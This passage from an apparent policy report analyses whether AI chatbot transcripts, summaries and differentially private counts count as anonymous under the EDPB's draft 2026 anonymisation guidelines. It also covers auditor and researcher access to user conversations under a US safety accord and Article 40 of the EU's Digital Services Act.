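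In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data can be personal for the organisation that sends it without being personal for the one that receives it. The sender in that case, the EU's Single Resolution Board, still had to tell commenters who would receive their comments, because it could identify them when it collected the comments. By the same logic, if an AI developer sends pseudonymised transcripts to a university, the transcripts may be anonymous for the university but remain personal data for the developer.

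The EDPB's July draft of *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) limits how far a developer can rely on this ruling. A contractor that processes data on a developer's behalf must treat it as personal data if the developer can identify people. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that the SRB case involved such a contractor, though the Court could not take that into account. A university that chooses its own research questions and methods is judged on whether it could identify the users itself. The logs are still personal data if the university is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who could identify the users.

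The draft also gives a contractual ban on re-identification less weight than a legal one, because the parties can change or ignore a contract. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey a legal ban unless there is evidence that they don't. Contracts can support technical protections, but neither contracts nor access limits make data anonymous by themselves. The EDPB also warns developers not to rely on a recipient's lack of motive, since motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident.

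Developers can apply the draft in two ways. Under the simplified approach, they assume that anyone might hold the data and have any available means of identifying people. This is stricter than the law requires, but a developer whose logs pass can be confident that they are anonymous. Under the contextual approach, developers consider each likely recipient separately. This is closer to the legal standard, but a developer may overlook what someone knows and wrongly conclude that its data is anonymous.

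One of the draft's examples shows how access limits can matter under the contextual approach. A research institute holds a table listing each patient's diagnosis, sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. The institute has strong security but assumes that over many years the table could reach hackers, accidental recipients or courts. None of them would know who was in the table, so they could not use it to look up a patient's diagnosis. The patients' friends and relatives might know, but the institute considers a leaked copy extremely unlikely to reach them.

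The nurse's transcript is more exposed than that table. A hacker who stole it wouldn't need to know already that she used the chatbot, because her job and town could lead to the staff page. Strong security makes theft less likely but leaves those clues in the text.

The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, and the final version may differ. EU lawmakers may also change the definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed stating in the GDPR that data is not personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the people in it. The EDPB and the EDPS urged lawmakers to reject this, and the July draft uses the existing definition.

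### Transcripts, summaries and counts under the EDPB's criteria

Under the draft, data is anonymous if it meets three criteria, which rule out isolation, linkage and inference. If it fails one, further analysis may still show that it is anonymous, for example because nobody who could exploit the weakness is likely to get the data.

| Form of release | Isolation | Linkage | Inference | Probable result |
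|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted transcripts | Fail | Often fail | Often fail | Personal data if published; possibly anonymous for a few researchers in a secure environment |
| Cluster summaries | Usually pass | Usually pass | Sometimes fail | Anonymous if tests find no leaks |
| Differentially private counts | Pass | Pass | Pass if ε is small and covers each user | Anonymous |

#### Redacted transcripts

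Almost every long transcript is unique, so it fails the first criterion even without a name. A pseudonym makes this worse, because the EDPB counts everything known to concern one person as a single record. The nurse's record would then include her cover letter and her half-marathon as well as her question about lithium.

A published collection is anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. Wen and Li confirmed matches for 43 of Anthropic's 1,250 interviews. Under the draft, one sufficiently certain match would make the whole collection personal data. The EDPB does not count an attack as successful if the attacker makes many guesses and cannot tell which are right. A mass attack that gets only 45% of the names right might therefore not count, but an attacker can often improve that share by keeping only the likeliest matches. The EDPB also expects AI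 agents to make searching and matching easier, and advises organisations to repeat their assessments from time to time.

#### Cluster summaries

A summary of 60 conversations usually contains no individual record, so it passes the first two criteria unless the model that wrote it included one person's details. The third criterion is harder to meet. In one of the EDPB's examples, a manager learns that everyone on a team answered a survey and that nobody gave the company's culture more than three out of five. The manager now knows that each of them is critical of the culture, even though the survey reported only totals. Similarly, if all five chatbot users at the dialysis unit had asked about lithium, a summary could reveal that about each of them.

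The EDPB draft lists partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours among possible attackers. Anyone can read a published summary, including the nurse's manager, so a developer that followed the draft would have to consider what the manager knows from work, which Anthropic's threat model leaves out.

#### Differentially private counts

A noisy count contains no records to isolate or link. The EDPB suggests testing whether an inference depends on someone's data by producing the release with and without that person's record and comparing what a reader could infer. Differential privacy limits the difference between these two cases. Under a footnote in the draft, an inference counts only if it significantly changes what the reader believes about the person, in a way that could affect how they act.

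The draft's criteria therefore fit differential privacy well, but only when ε is small. At ε = 0.1, a 1% suspicion that the nurse is in the data can rise to at most 1.1%, which should not change anyone's behaviour. At ε = 10 the limit is 99.6%, so the guarantee alone would not satisfy the third criterion. A guarantee that covers only one conversation may also be insufficient, since the nurse's record includes every conversation of hers that the developer can link.

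The EDPB also accepts that anonymous data can support conclusions about groups, which differential privacy does not prevent. In the EDPB's example, a bank learns from old loans that people with certain traits often fail to repay, and infers that a new applicant with those traits is a high risk. The old data could still be anonymous, because the applicant was never in it.

The original logs remain personal data for the developer, whatever form the release takes. The developer also needs a legal basis for anonymising them, and an additional exemption for health data such as the nurse's medication. The EDPB tells organisations not to describe data as "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

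### Will auditors and vetted researchers get access?

The US accord of 29 September 2026 promises outside audits of six AI companies but sets no terms for access to users' conversations. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary two-page agreement. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and report to an independent committee of the board.

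The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai's company sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair. An auditor who agrees to a narrow scope could give a company a favourable report without seeing the relevant evidence.

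An auditor could estimate how much misuse a company's monitoring catches without any user data, by sending invented attacks through test accounts and counting the alerts. But the auditor would have to read real conversations to find out how often the monitoring flags innocent users, or what kinds of real misuse it misses. A secure environment would suit that work, since the auditor needs to read the text but not keep it.

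Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a firmer right to request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines, so they can study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to public health or to minors. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator decides on each request and can require researchers to use the data in a secure environment. The company can ask for changes to the request if access would seriously weaken its security or reveal trade secrets. Detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025.

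The researchers' right of access covers a chatbot service only after the European Commission has designated it as a very large platform or search engine, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. But designating the search feature would not necessarily give researchers access to conversations in which ChatGPT never searched the web. They might therefore have no right to see the nurse's request for help with her written warning, even though a court could still order OpenAI to produce it.
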